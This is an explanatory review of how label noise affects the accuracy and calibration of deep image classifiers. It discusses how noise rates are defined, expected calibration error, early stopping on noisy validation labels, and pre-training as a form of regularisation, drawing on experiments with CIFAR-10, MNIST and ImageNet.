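# Regularisation and robustness to label noise in deep networks

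## What are label noise, regularisation and calibration?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes, such as cat or truck. Deep neural networks do this through many layers of adjustable numbers, called weights, which they learn from labelled examples. Some of those labels are wrong because annotators misread blurred pictures, mix up similar classes or click carelessly, or because researchers studying the problem replace correct labels with wrong ones on purpose. Label noise means training labels that differ from the true labels, whatever the cause.

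Deep networks have enough weights to memorise wrong labels. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) showed that several standard networks easily fit training sets whose labels are entirely random, although nothing in such data carries over to new inputs. Yet even when a third of the training labels are wrong, a network often still picks the right class for most new images if training stops early or starts from a network already trained on other images. It is much less clear whether anyone can trust the probability that comes with each prediction.

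Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019) proved in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* that a simple network trained on well-separated clusters of data fits the correct labels first, so stopping early leaves the wrong ones unlearned. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) found experimentally in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* that pre-training lowers the error of networks that learn from corrupted labels. Separately, they found that it improves networks' predicted probabilities. Olmin and Lindsten (2022) argued in *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* that theory can explain why accuracy is robust to label noise, but that the same theory does not guarantee robust probabilities.

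### Kinds of label noise

Let X be the input and K the number of classes. The clean label Y is the one we want to predict, and the noisy label Ỹ is the one in the training set. The clean class probabilities g(x) are the probabilities of each clean label given the input x, and g̃(x) are those of each noisy label. Even the clean probabilities need not all be 0 or 1, since a tiny, smudged picture may leave doubt about what it shows.

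Models of noise differ in what the chance of an error depends on. Under symmetric noise, every label flips with the same probability ω, and a flipped label is equally likely to become any of the other classes. With ω = 0.2 and ten classes, a photograph of a cat has an 80% chance of keeping its label and about a 2.2% chance each of being relabelled "dog" or "truck". People rarely mislabel pictures this way, as *A Survey on Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) notes, but symmetric noise is easy to generate and remains the main baseline for experiments.

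Simple non-uniform noise lets the rate vary with the input while still spreading the errors evenly. Olmin and Lindsten, who build their theory on it, define it as

P(Ỹ = ỹ | Y = y, X = x) = 1 − ω(x) if ỹ = y, and ω(x)/(K − 1) otherwise,

with ω(x) below (K − 1)/K. If annotators got 5% of sharp photographs and 30% of blurred ones wrong, and chose at random among the wrong classes whenever they erred, that would be simple non-uniform noise. The upper limit keeps the correct label more likely than any single wrong one; with ten classes it sits at 90%.

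Class-dependent noise makes some wrong labels more likely than others, depending on the true class. A table of probabilities, the transition matrix, gives the chance that an image of class i is labelled as class j, regardless of the particular image. The usual test case is CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 colour photographs, 32 pixels square, in ten classes. For its class-dependent experiments, *Mitigating Label Noise through Data Ambiguation* (2023) relabelled trucks as automobiles, birds as airplanes and deer as horses, and swapped cats with dogs, each with probability 0.4.

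With instance-dependent noise, both the rate and the direction of the errors can depend on the image. For example, people may mistake a deer for a horse only when the image is blurred. Gu, Masotto and colleagues (2021), in *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise*, simulated this noise by training a set of "rater" networks on part of the data and using their predictions, including the mistakes, as labels for the rest. They measured the distance between these labels and real human labels, adjusted to the same error rate, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. At their lowest noise level, the simulated labels were slightly closer to the human labels (0.180) than labels with class-dependent noise (0.196) or symmetric noise (0.207).

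To study real human label noise, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to relabel the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, with three workers per image. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10N, has several versions. Any one worker's label is wrong about 17–18% of the time. A majority vote lowers the error rate to 9%, and a deliberately bad version, which takes a wrong label wherever at least one worker gave one, raises it to 40%. Workers confused trucks and automobiles far more often than other pairs, and they mostly mislabelled animals as other animals. Wei and colleagues also tested whether the errors depend only on an image's class, and concluded that they depend on the individual image as well. Proofs for symmetric or simple non-uniform noise therefore assume simpler errors than those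 human annotators make.

### How much noise is "30% noise"?

The same noise rate can mean different amounts of label error, depending on how symmetric noise is defined. *Which Strategies Matter for Noisy Label Classification?* (2020) notes two definitions in earlier work. In one, a selected label changes to one of the K − 1 wrong classes. In the other, its new class is drawn at random from all K classes, so the label may not change.

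Hendrycks and colleagues describe their corruption in words as a move to a randomly chosen incorrect class, but their formula follows the second definition. For a corruption strength s, the transition matrix is

(1 − s)I + s11ᵀ/K.

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves every label unchanged, and 11ᵀ/K has 1/K in every cell, which redraws every label uniformly at random. A label therefore keeps its true class with probability 1 − s + s/K, and the actual flip probability is ω = s(K − 1)/K. With ten classes, strength s = 0.6 flips 54% of the labels, and s = 1 flips 90%, because a tenth of the redrawn labels match their true class by chance.

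The gap between the share of labels redrawn at random and the share that end up wrong grows as the number of classes shrinks. In a two-class simulation by Li and colleagues, 30% of the labels were "corrupted", but half of those were redrawn unchanged, so only about 15% flipped. One experiment in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) uses 5,600 images with clean labels and 1,400 images of cats and dogs with random labels. A fifth of the labels are therefore random, but only about a tenth are wrong. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) instead uses the ratio of noisy to clean labels, where 90% noisy labels means nine noisy labels for every clean one. The flip probability ω counts only the labels that change, which makes it the safest figure to compare across papers.

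### Training, overfitting and regularisation

A classification network outputs a vector f(x) of K probabilities that add up to one for each input. Training needs a loss, a number that measures how badly this output matches the label. The standard choice is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the labelled class. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01.

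Gradient descent then works out, for every weight, in which direction a small change would lower the average loss, and moves all the weights a small step that way:

W ← W − η∇L(W),

where η is the step size. In practice each step uses a small random batch of examples (stochastic gradient descent), and one pass through the whole training set is an epoch. The arithmetic of cross-entropy shows why wrong labels are dangerous here. Once the network handles the ordinary examples well, a cat labelled "truck" has a loss dozens of times larger than theirs, and much of the remaining gain comes from fitting it.

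Overfitting happens when training improves the fit to the training set but worsens predictions on new inputs. With label noise, overfitting is largely memorisation, in which the network fits individual labels that no pattern shared with other examples could predict. A network that fits every training label exactly, including the wrong ones, interpolates the data.

Regularisation is any training choice that restrains memorising. Some authors use the word only for explicit methods such as weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, or dropout, which switches off random units during training. *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (2018) also lists implicit forms, including stochastic gradient descent itself and early stopping, which ends training before the network has fitted all its labels. Olmin and Lindsten also use the broad sense, counting early stopping and pre-training as regularisation.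 Pre-training first fits the network to a large data set for some other task, then fine-tunes it on the task at hand. It counts as regularisation because fine-tuning can be short, which leaves less time for memorising.

The researchers who trained networks on random labels concluded that explicit regularisation is neither necessary nor sufficient for good predictions on new data. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why this troubled the classical theory. If something had kept the networks effectively simple, they should have failed to fit random labels and had a high training error, but their training error was close to zero.

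### What a loss aims at

A model's risk is its expected loss over the whole distribution of inputs and labels, not just the training set. The risk minimiser is the model with the lowest risk, which training would reach with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. A loss is strictly proper if its expected value is lowest only when the model outputs the true probabilities.

Cross-entropy passes this test, and for two classes the proof takes a line. Let g be the true probability of class 1 for some input, and p the network's output. The expected loss is

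−g log p − (1 − g) log(1 − p),

and its derivative, −g/p + (1 − g)/(1 − p), is zero only at p = g. Mean absolute error, the summed distance between the output probabilities and a label written as zeros and ones, fails it. Its expected value is 2g(1 − p) + 2(1 − g)p, a straight line in p, so the minimum lies at one end. When the true probability is 0.7, the best output under this loss is 1.

Minimising a strictly proper loss recovers the probabilities of the training labels. If those labels are noisy, the risk minimiser is g̃ instead of g. For example, if a picture certainly shows a cat and ω = 0.2, the minimiser of cross-entropy gives "cat" a probability of 1 on clean labels and 0.8 on noisy ones. A real network has limited data and may not reach this minimiser, or may pass it and start to memorise the training labels.

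### Calibration

A network's confidence is the probability it gives to its predicted class. The network is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80 out of 100 predictions made with 80% confidence are correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) uses this definition. Olmin and Lindsten use a stricter one, which requires the whole vector of K probabilities to match the frequencies of all K classes. Both conditions are weaker than recovering g. For example, a model that ignores its input and gives each of ten equally common classes a probability of 0.1 is calibrated but useless for telling the classes apart.

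The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the test predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/n) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|.

Here are two invented models, each with 1,000 test predictions, of which 800 are right.

| Model | Confidence bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share of ECE |
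|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40–60% | 200 | 55% | 50% | 5 points | 1.0 |
| A | 60–80% | 300 | 75% | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| A | 80–100% | 500 | 95% | 95% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 40–60% | 100 | 55% | 45% | 10 points | 1.0 |
| B | 60–80% | 100 | 75% | 55% | 20 points | 2.0 |
| B | 80–100% | 800 | 97.5% | 87.5% | 10 points | 8.0 |

Both models have an accuracy of 80%, but A has an ECE of 1% and B of 11%. Someone who acts without a second look whenever confidence exceeds 80% will be wrong one time in twenty with A, and one time in eight with B. (The measure is a rough one: overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin cancel out.)

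Accuracy and calibration can also diverge in real networks. Guo and colleagues followed a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and saw its test error fall from 29% to 27% during a stretch of training in which its cross-entropy on test data got worse. Its probabilities were overfitting while its choice of class still improved. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that some newer families of networks are both accurate and well calibrated. Label noise can also make a network underconfident. In a small two-class example, Olmin and Lindsten trained one network on clean labels and another on labels flipped with probability 0.2, both with early stopping. The networks had similar accuracy on clean test data, 0.992 and 0.984, but the second network's probabilities were visibly less certain.

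### Calibrated to which labels?

ECE depends partly on accuracy, which is measured against the test labels. The earlier network gives every clear picture of a cat a probability of 0.8. If all the test pictures are equally clear, it is right every time when checked against clean labels, and its ECE is 20%. With the same 20% noise in the test labels, this unchanged network is right 80% of the time, and its ECE is zero.

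Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, observed this with human errors. They reduced CIFAR-10N to two classes, animal and vehicle, and adjusted an existing model's probabilities to match the average of the workers' answers. ECE against those answers fell from 2.8% to 0.45%, while ECE against the original CIFAR-10 labels rose.

Calibration scores can also mislead when annotators disagree because the input is ambiguous rather than by mistake. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, built a three-class example in which opinion splits 70 to 30 on one group of inputs, and a majority vote hides the split. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides the network's raw scores by a single number, cut the ECE against the voted labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised it from 6.26% to 9.64% against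 labels drawn from the full spread of opinion. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) argues that even a model that perfectly reproduced the spread of human judgements would look badly calibrated when scored against the majority.

For label noise proper, the clean labels are the ones that matter, because the model is meant to predict them. Researchers who corrupt a benchmark themselves can keep a clean test set and evaluate the model on it. A hospital whose labels all come from the same fallible annotators has no clean test set, so an ordinary ECE computed on its held-out data measures calibration to the noisy labels.

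## How well does early stopping preserve accuracy?

Early stopping can protect accuracy only if a network learns the useful patterns in its data before it memorises the wrong labels. Experiments in 2016 and 2017 showed that networks can memorise almost anything but tend to do so late in training.

### Patterns first, noise later

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang and colleagues gave every CIFAR-10 training image a random class and left the training settings unchanged. A network with about 1.6 million weights still reached 100% accuracy on those labels, but 9.8% on the test set. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, another network fitted 95.2% of the random labels. When they corrupted only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted the whole training set at every noise level, and test error rose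 steadily with the noise level towards the 90% expected from random guessing.

Those test errors were measured at the end of training, so they show how the networks perform without early stopping. For clean labels, Zhang and colleagues also looked at the epoch with the best test accuracy. On ImageNet, without explicit regularisation, test accuracy was 63.2% at that epoch and 59.8% at the end of training. On CIFAR-10, they saw no benefit from stopping earlier.

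In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained networks on CIFAR-10 and MNIST (small greyscale images of handwritten digits) with between 20% and 80% of the labels replaced by random ones. On both datasets, validation accuracy peaked while the networks still had many training labels left to fit, then fell as they fitted the noise. Arpit and colleagues also measured how often a tiny change to an image's pixels could change the predicted class. This became much more common as the networks fitted the noise, which suggests that they had to bend the boundaries between classes around individual images.

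Another of their experiments suggests why networks learn real patterns first. They trained a network for one epoch 100 times, each time from different random starting weights. With real labels, the network classified many images correctly in nearly every run and others incorrectly in nearly every run, so some images were clearly easier than others. With random labels, the differences were much smaller. Easy images presumably share a pattern with many others, which randomly labelled images rarely do.

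### Many wrong labels for each right one

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick and colleagues kept each training image with its correct label and added many copies with random labels. With 100 random labels for every clean one, about 89% of the MNIST labels were wrong, just below the 90% that purely random labels would give with ten classes. A four-layer convolutional network still classified 91% of the test digits correctly. On CIFAR-10, with ten random labels per clean one, a 101-layer network reached 85% accuracy. On ImageNet, with five random labels per clean one, the correct class was among the network's top five predictions for 70% of test images.

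These results are less comparable to ordinary noise experiments than they look. Most researchers create noise by overwriting correct labels, so more noise also means fewer correct examples. Rolnick and colleagues found that losing correct examples does more damage than adding wrong ones. Their network needed about 2,000 clean labels to reach 90% accuracy on MNIST with ten random labels per clean label, and about 10,000 with fifty.

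Repeated images do not appear to explain the robustness, even though no network can fit ten contradictory labels for the same picture. Rolnick and colleagues tested this on a subset of MNIST with 2,500 clean labels by putting the random labels either on the same images or on new ones, and the results were essentially identical.

They also tested noise in which some wrong labels were more common than others, with 20 noisy labels per clean one. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the correct one. Their explanation is that the weight updates from random labels in a training batch roughly cancel out, while those from correct labels add up. In line with this, larger batches made a small network more robust.

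### Stopping early against training to the end

Li and colleagues compared early stopping with training for 200 epochs. They trained a four-layer network with 4.8 million weights on 50,000 MNIST digits, at several levels of label corruption. After 200 epochs, the network fitted the corrupted labels almost perfectly, and its accuracy against the true labels had dropped on both training and test images. When they stopped after a few iterations, test accuracy stayed high. Even with half the labels corrupted, the stopped network gave nearly all the training images their true labels, including images that were mislabelled in the training data.

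Since some redrawn labels match the true class, 50% corruption here makes only about 45% of labels wrong. A network that recovers every true label will therefore match only about 55% of its training labels, so low training accuracy is a good sign here. This also explains why the stopped network's accuracy on the corrupted training labels fell linearly as corruption rose.

MNIST is an easy test because digits of the same class look alike, and Li and colleagues report that the effect is weaker on richer data. They trained ResNet-20, a 20-layer network, on CIFAR-10, stopped early, and plotted the loss of each of the 50,000 training images. With 30% corruption, the images with clean labels and those with corrupted labels formed two nearly separate groups, so sorting the images by loss would have identified most of the wrong labels. With 50% corruption, the groups overlapped, and removing the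 high-loss images would have discarded many correct labels too.

In a small artificial data set of 400 points in two clusters, the corrupted points had clearly higher losses than the clean ones at iteration 80. By iteration 4,500 the network had fitted both, and the gap had closed. In a separate run on 3,000 MNIST digits, the weights moved farther from their starting values when the network fitted more heavily corrupted labels, as the theorem predicts.

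Hendrycks and colleagues trained a wide residual network for a long time with 60% label corruption. Although they cut the step size at epochs 80, 120 and 160, the network eventually began to memorise the wrong labels and its accuracy fell. On clean data, by contrast, longer training lets a network that starts from random weights catch up with a pre-trained one.

The most useful measurements of how much accuracy is lost come from Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*. They trained a 28-layer wide residual network with ordinary cross-entropy and compared its accuracy on clean test data at the last epoch with its accuracy at the epoch that scored best on 5,000 held-out images with equally noisy labels. The table gives averages over three runs.

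| Data | Noise | Accuracy at last epoch | Accuracy at chosen epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Symmetric, 20% | 86.3% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Symmetric, 40% | 74.2% | 90.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Symmetric, 60% | 59.2% | 82.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Class-dependent, 40% | 79.5% | 89.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Symmetric, 20% | 70.6% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Symmetric, 40% | 56.0% | 66.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Symmetric, 60% | 38.3% | 57.9% |
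| CIFAR-100 | Class-dependent, 40% | 51.1% | 54.5% |

Early stopping recovers much of the accuracy lost to label noise, and recovers more as symmetric noise increases. On CIFAR-10, however, the early-stopped network's accuracy still falls by 11 points between 20% and 60% noise. Part of this drop comes from having fewer correct labels to learn from, rather than from memorisation.

Class-dependent noise lowers accuracy more than symmetric noise that corrupts the same share of labels. On CIFAR-10, class-dependent noise affects only five of the ten classes, so a 40% flip rate in those classes makes 20% of all labels wrong. Accuracy is lower than under 20% symmetric noise at both the last and the chosen epoch.

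The gain was much smaller on Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing photographs with real label errors. Chen and colleagues started from a pre-trained 50-layer network, and choosing the epoch raised accuracy from 68.1% to 69.1%.

### Choosing the epoch with noisy labels

The standard way to choose a stopping point is to measure accuracy on a held-out validation set after each epoch and stop once accuracy has not improved for a set number of epochs, called the patience. If the same annotators labelled both sets, the validation labels are as noisy as the training labels.

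*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) notes that most studies report either the best test accuracy of any epoch or the average over the last few epochs. Both figures require the test set, and the best-epoch accuracy is an upper limit that nobody could count on reaching without clean labels. The benchmark therefore also reports test accuracy at the epoch chosen using a noisy validation set.

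Under symmetric noise, a noisy validation set picks well, and a short calculation shows why. Let A be the network's accuracy against clean labels. A prediction can match a noisy label in two ways:

- The prediction is right and the label did not flip. This has probability A(1 − ω).
- The prediction is wrong and the label flipped to the same wrong class. This has probability (1 − A)·ω/(K − 1).

Adding the two and collecting the terms in A gives

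noisy accuracy = (1 − ωK/(K − 1))·A + ω/(K − 1).

This is linear in A, and it increases with A as long as ω is below (K − 1)/K. With ten classes and ω = 0.4, a network with a clean accuracy of 0.9 scores 0.544 on the noisy labels, and one with 0.8 scores 0.489. The more accurate network still scores higher, though both scores are low. Toner and Storkey (2024) checked the relation in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* by training a network on MNIST with 36% symmetric noise. They plotted noisy against clean accuracy after every epoch, and the points fell almost exactly on the predicted line.

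The noise shrinks differences in accuracy, so detecting them takes more validation images. In the example, a gap of 10 points in clean accuracy becomes 5.6 points. With 5,000 images, the standard error of a noisy accuracy near 50% is about 0.7 points, equivalent to 1.3 points of clean accuracy. Comparing two epochs on the same images is somewhat more precise, because they share part of the error. Chen and colleagues prove that with 1,000 noisy validation labels, the measured score will exceed the true noisy accuracy by at most 4.8 points, with 99% probability. At ω = 0.4, that margin corresponds to 8.6 points of clean accuracy, so the bound is too coarse for choosing between neighbouring epochs, although they call it very tight.

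The calculation also assumes that, given an image's true class, the noisy label is independent of the network's prediction. Training images violate this assumption because the network has seen their labels and may have memorised them. Held-out images satisfy it if the noise depends only on the true class. If annotators and the network both mistake a blurred deer for a horse, however, the calculation treats the network's error as evidence of accuracy.

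*Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* gives a case where the ranking fails.

In that 2021 paper, the researchers added 40% instance-dependent noise to the training and validation labels of CIFAR10H, a set of CIFAR-10 images that many people had labelled. One classifier was the more accurate of two on clean labels, at 69.9%, but scored lower than the other on the noisy validation labels, at 45.9%.

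### When class-dependent noise reverses the ranking

Noise that depends only on the class can also reverse a ranking, because it makes some errors cheaper than others. Suppose that ten classes are equally common, that annotators label 40% of cats as dogs, and that they get everything else right. Here are two invented networks:

| Network | Its only errors | Clean accuracy | Noisy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
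| A | Calls 60% of cats dogs | 94% | 94.8% |
| B | Calls 30% of trucks ships | 97% | 93.0% |

Network B is better, but network A scores higher against the noisy labels. Calling a cat a dog lowers the score only slightly because many of the cats are labelled "dog", whereas every misclassified truck is counted as an error.

Chen and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for class-dependent noise. If each class keeps its correct label more often than it receives any particular wrong one, a perfect classifier has the highest possible noisy accuracy, and any classifier near this maximum also has nearly perfect clean accuracy. This does not guarantee that noisy accuracy ranks two mediocre networks correctly. Toner and Storkey prove that symmetric noise at a uniform rate, below the usual limit, is the only kind that preserves the best choice for every data set and every collection of classifiers.

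They also used noisy validation accuracy to choose the depth of a decision tree, a classifier that applies a series of yes-or-no tests, on data where 42% of labels had flipped to a paired class. The chosen tree's clean accuracy was 18% below the best available. But when they trained a neural network on the same data, its noisy and clean accuracies peaked at almost the same epoch.

Stopping on noisy labels also worked well for neural networks in Toner and Storkey's wider tests, which compared it with stopping on clean labels across ten noisy data sets and six losses. In 93% of the 60 combinations, stopping on noisy labels did at least as well or the two results overlapped within their margins of error. That criterion is generous when each result comes from only three runs, and in one combination the margin was 28 points either way. Still, most of the differences were small, and Toner and Storkey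 say that their theory does not explain why the method works so well beyond symmetric noise. The method stopped working well once a wrong label became more likely than the correct one. In their class-dependent version of MNIST, this happened at a noise rate of 33%, and the results of noisy and clean stopping diverged immediately above that rate.

In their experiments on CIFAR-10 with class-dependent noise, training to the end beat early stopping for all six losses, even when the validation labels were clean, so noisy validation labels cannot explain the gap. With cross-entropy, training to the end reached 84.5% and early stopping 83.6%, but with some other losses the difference exceeded four percentage points. The likely cause is the rule of stopping after ten epochs without improvement, which would have ended training before a later rise in accuracy. Saving the network after every epoch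 and choosing at the end, as Chen and colleagues did, avoids the problem but requires a full training run.

### Stopping without a validation set

Holding out images for validation leaves fewer for training, and a single stopping point may not suit every part of a network. *Understanding and Improving Early Stopping for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) proposes progressive early stopping, which trains the early layers first and then trains the later layers, which overfit more readily, for fewer epochs. The method needs no validation set, but the user has to choose the number of epochs for each part in advance. Toner and Storkey object that it is unclear how to choose these numbers without clean data.

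*Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (Yuan, Feng and Liu, 2025) introduces Label Wave, a method that uses only the training set to decide when to stop. It tracks how much the network's predictions on the training images change from one epoch to the next, and stops training when these changes reach a minimum. This minimum usually comes just before the network starts to fit many wrong labels. The method relies on this observed pattern rather than a proof, but it leaves all the labelled data available for training.

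A network's past predictions can also help to judge the labels of individual images. *ChronoSelect* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) keeps four running summaries of these predictions for each image, from long-term to recent. If the loss falls steadily from the oldest summary to the newest, the method treats the label as usable. Otherwise, it treats the label as noisy and trains on the image without it. This replaces one stopping point for the whole data set with a separate decision for each image.

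A more recent signal comes from the gradients, the directions in which individual examples push the weights. Bathula and Joshi (2026), in *Fisher Rank Inflation*, measure how widely these pushes spread in the network's last layer. Their measure, the effective rank, is

exp(−Σₖ pₖ log pₖ),

where pₖ is the share of the variation that lies along the k-th main direction. It equals 1 if all the variation lies along one line, and 50 if it is spread evenly over 50 directions. Examples that share a pattern push in similar directions, while wrong labels add scattered pushes of their own. The effective rank therefore rises as the network memorises them and falls again once it has fitted them.

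On CIFAR-10, the peak effective rank of an 18-layer network rose from about 29 with clean labels to 97 with 60% symmetric noise. At 50% noise, 95 of the 100 training examples that contributed most to the peak had wrong labels. Bathula and Joshi checked whether the measure merely picks out difficult images, and found that correctly labelled images with high losses contributed almost nothing. The pattern also appeared with the human labelling errors in the worst version of CIFAR-10N, where effective rank began to rise an average of 29 ± 13 epochs before test accuracy fell.

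A warning that early would be valuable, but the method cannot yet give one during training. Bathula and Joshi date the start of the rise to the epoch when the effective rank has risen by 20% of its total increase, which is known only after training ends. In vision transformers, a newer family of image networks, the lead time also depended more heavily on the chosen thresholds.

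## How much does pre-training protect accuracy?

Hendrycks and colleagues expected pre-training to help because, like early stopping, it can limit how long a network trains on the noisy labels. They were also responding to a 2018 paper by Kaiming He and colleagues, which argued that pre-training on ImageNet speeds up training but does not improve final accuracy. Hendrycks and colleagues accepted this for clean labels and tested whether it holds for noisy ones.

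### The label-corruption experiment

The experiment used a 40-layer wide residual network pre-trained on Downsampled ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet shrunk to the size of CIFAR's images. All the network's weights were then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 with corrupted labels. The comparison networks had the same architecture but started from random weights.

They repeated this at eleven corruption strengths, from s = 0 to s = 1 in steps of 0.1, and plotted the error on clean test data against the strength. They then measured the area under this curve, with straight lines between the points. Since s runs from 0 to 1, the area is the average test error over that range. Without some trusted labels it cannot reach zero, because at s = 1 the labels are completely random and the error on CIFAR-10 is about 90%, which alone adds 4.5 points to the area.

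Hendrycks and colleagues also combined pre-training with two existing methods for correcting label noise. Forward Correction first trains a network on the noisy labels to estimate the transition matrix. It then trains a second network and multiplies that network's predicted probabilities by the matrix before comparing them with the noisy labels. Gold Loss Correction estimates the matrix using a small set of examples whose labels are known to be clean.

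| Area under the error curve (%) | No correction | Forward Correction | Gold Loss Correction, 5% trusted | Gold Loss Correction, 10% trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, from scratch | 28.7 | 25.5 | 14.0 | 11.5 |
| CIFAR-10, pre-trained | 15.9 | 15.7 | 7.2 | 6.4 |
| CIFAR-100, from scratch | 55.4 | 52.6 | 46.8 | 38.9 |
| CIFAR-100, pre-trained | 39.1 | 42.8 | 33.7 | 28.4 |

With no correction for label noise, pre-training cut the average error by 45% on CIFAR-10 and by 29% on CIFAR-100. These reductions were much larger than those Forward Correction gave a network trained from scratch. A pre-trained network with 5% trusted labels also had a lower average error than one trained from scratch with 10%.

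ImageNet contains many of the same animals and vehicles as CIFAR-10, so the pre-trained network may already have learned those classes from correct labels. To test this, Hendrycks and colleagues removed 153 related classes from ImageNet and pre-trained again. The area under the error curve on CIFAR-10 was 14.5, slightly better than after pre-training on all the classes.

Two further checks used another architecture, the All Convolutional Network, and pre-training on Places365, a dataset of scene photographs. The gain on CIFAR-10 largely persisted, with areas of 14.8 with pre-training and 23.7 without for the other architecture, and 19.3 and 28.7 for Places365. On CIFAR-100 the gain fell from 16.3 points to 5.5 with the other architecture and 5.9 with Places365, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

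### Pre-training or gentle training?

The two groups of networks differed in more than their starting weights. The networks trained from scratch ran for 100 epochs with dropout and an initial learning rate (the step size η) of 0.1. In the experiment without correction, the pre-trained networks ran for 10 epochs without dropout, starting at 0.001. Both learning rates fell on the same kind of schedule, so for the same number of batches per epoch, the pre-trained networks' step sizes added up to about a thousandth of the others' total, which left them little opportunity to memorise anything.

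This leaves three possible reasons for the gain, which may all be partly true:

- **Better starting features.** The pre-trained network already separates many kinds of objects, so it can learn the classes from fewer correct labels.
- **Less movement.** Its weights stay near a starting point that no wrong label has influenced.
- **Fewer updates.** It stops before it has had time to fit individual labels, as in early stopping.

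The third reason could account for a lot. Chen and colleagues gained 23 points at 60% symmetric noise just by choosing a better epoch for a network trained from scratch. A baseline trained for a fixed 100 epochs misses that gain.

The results with Forward Correction also suggest that a low learning rate may matter. On CIFAR-100, adding this correction to a pre-trained network made it worse, raising the area from 39.1 to 42.8. Hendrycks and colleagues had used a learning rate ten times higher for the correction methods, because the corrections made training more variable. The higher rate may have let the network memorise more, though the correction itself may also have worsened the result.

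None of this undermines the practical advice to pre-train and then fine-tune briefly. A network starting from random weights would learn very little in 10 epochs at a learning rate of 0.001, so such gentle training works only after pre-training. But this also means the experiment cannot separate the benefit of the starting weights from the benefit of stopping early.

Szczecina, Pellegrino and Fieguth (2025), in *Pre-Train To Gain*, came closer to separating them by training every network on the noisy labels for 10 epochs. They compared 18-layer residual networks that started from random weights, ImageNet weights, or weights they had pre-trained with SimCLR on the CIFAR-10 images without labels. SimCLR is a self-supervised method that makes two altered versions of each image (by cropping it or changing its colours, for example) and trains the network to give both versions similar features.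 The table shows accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images, averaged over five runs.

| Wrong labels | From scratch | ImageNet weights | SimCLR on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.3% | 89.4% | 88.6% |
| 20% | 80.4% | 87.3% | 86.5% |
| 40% | 73.0% | 81.9% | 82.8% |
| 60% | 59.5% | 74.0% | 77.5% |
| 80% | 27.3% | 33.7% | 57.2% |

With the number of epochs held equal, ImageNet weights still improved accuracy at every noise level. The lead was already 6.2 points on clean labels, so that much of it can't be attributed to robustness to noise. It grew to 8.9 points at 40% noise and 14.5 at 60%, of which about 3 and 8 points look like extra robustness. At 80% noise the lead fell to 6.4 points, with a standard deviation of 7.2 between runs, so the benefit there is uncertain. Szczecina and colleagues describe ImageNet weights as offering little or no advantage at high noise, which fits the result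 at 80% noise but not the one at 60%.

Comparing networks after equal training is not quite fair either, because 10 epochs are too few for a network that starts from random weights. Chen and colleagues' early-stopped network, which was larger and trained for longer, had no pre-training but did better at 60% symmetric noise than any network in this table.

A longer run deals with part of this objection. Szczecina and colleagues trained networks for 100 epochs on CIFAR-100 with 60% wrong labels. The network pre-trained with SimCLR reached its best accuracy sooner than the one trained from scratch, and that accuracy was higher. It also overfitted more slowly. Choosing the best epoch for each network would not have removed the gap, which suggests that pre-training helps by providing better starting features as well as by shortening training. However, this pre-training was self-supervised and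 used the same images, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues pre-trained on ImageNet.

In another comparison, *SCARF* (Bahri, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) tested networks with and without pre-training on 69 tabular data sets, where each example is a row of numbers and categories. For pre-training, the researchers replaced 60% of the entries in a row with values drawn from other rows, and trained the network to match the altered row to the original. They then fine-tuned it on labels of which 30% had been redrawn at random. They stopped training both kinds of network after three epochs without improvement on a clean validation set.

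Under this stopping rule, pre-training improved accuracy by about 2–3% in relative terms, compared with 1–2% on clean labels. These averages may overstate the benefit, since Bahri and colleagues left out data sets on which the two results were too close to tell apart. The findings may also not hold for photographs or heavier noise, because the tests used tabular data and redrew only 30% of the labels, which is mild noise, especially with few classes. Still, when both networks could stop training at a good point, pre-training added little protection against noise beyond the benefit it gives on clean labels.

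### Other kinds of noise and other images

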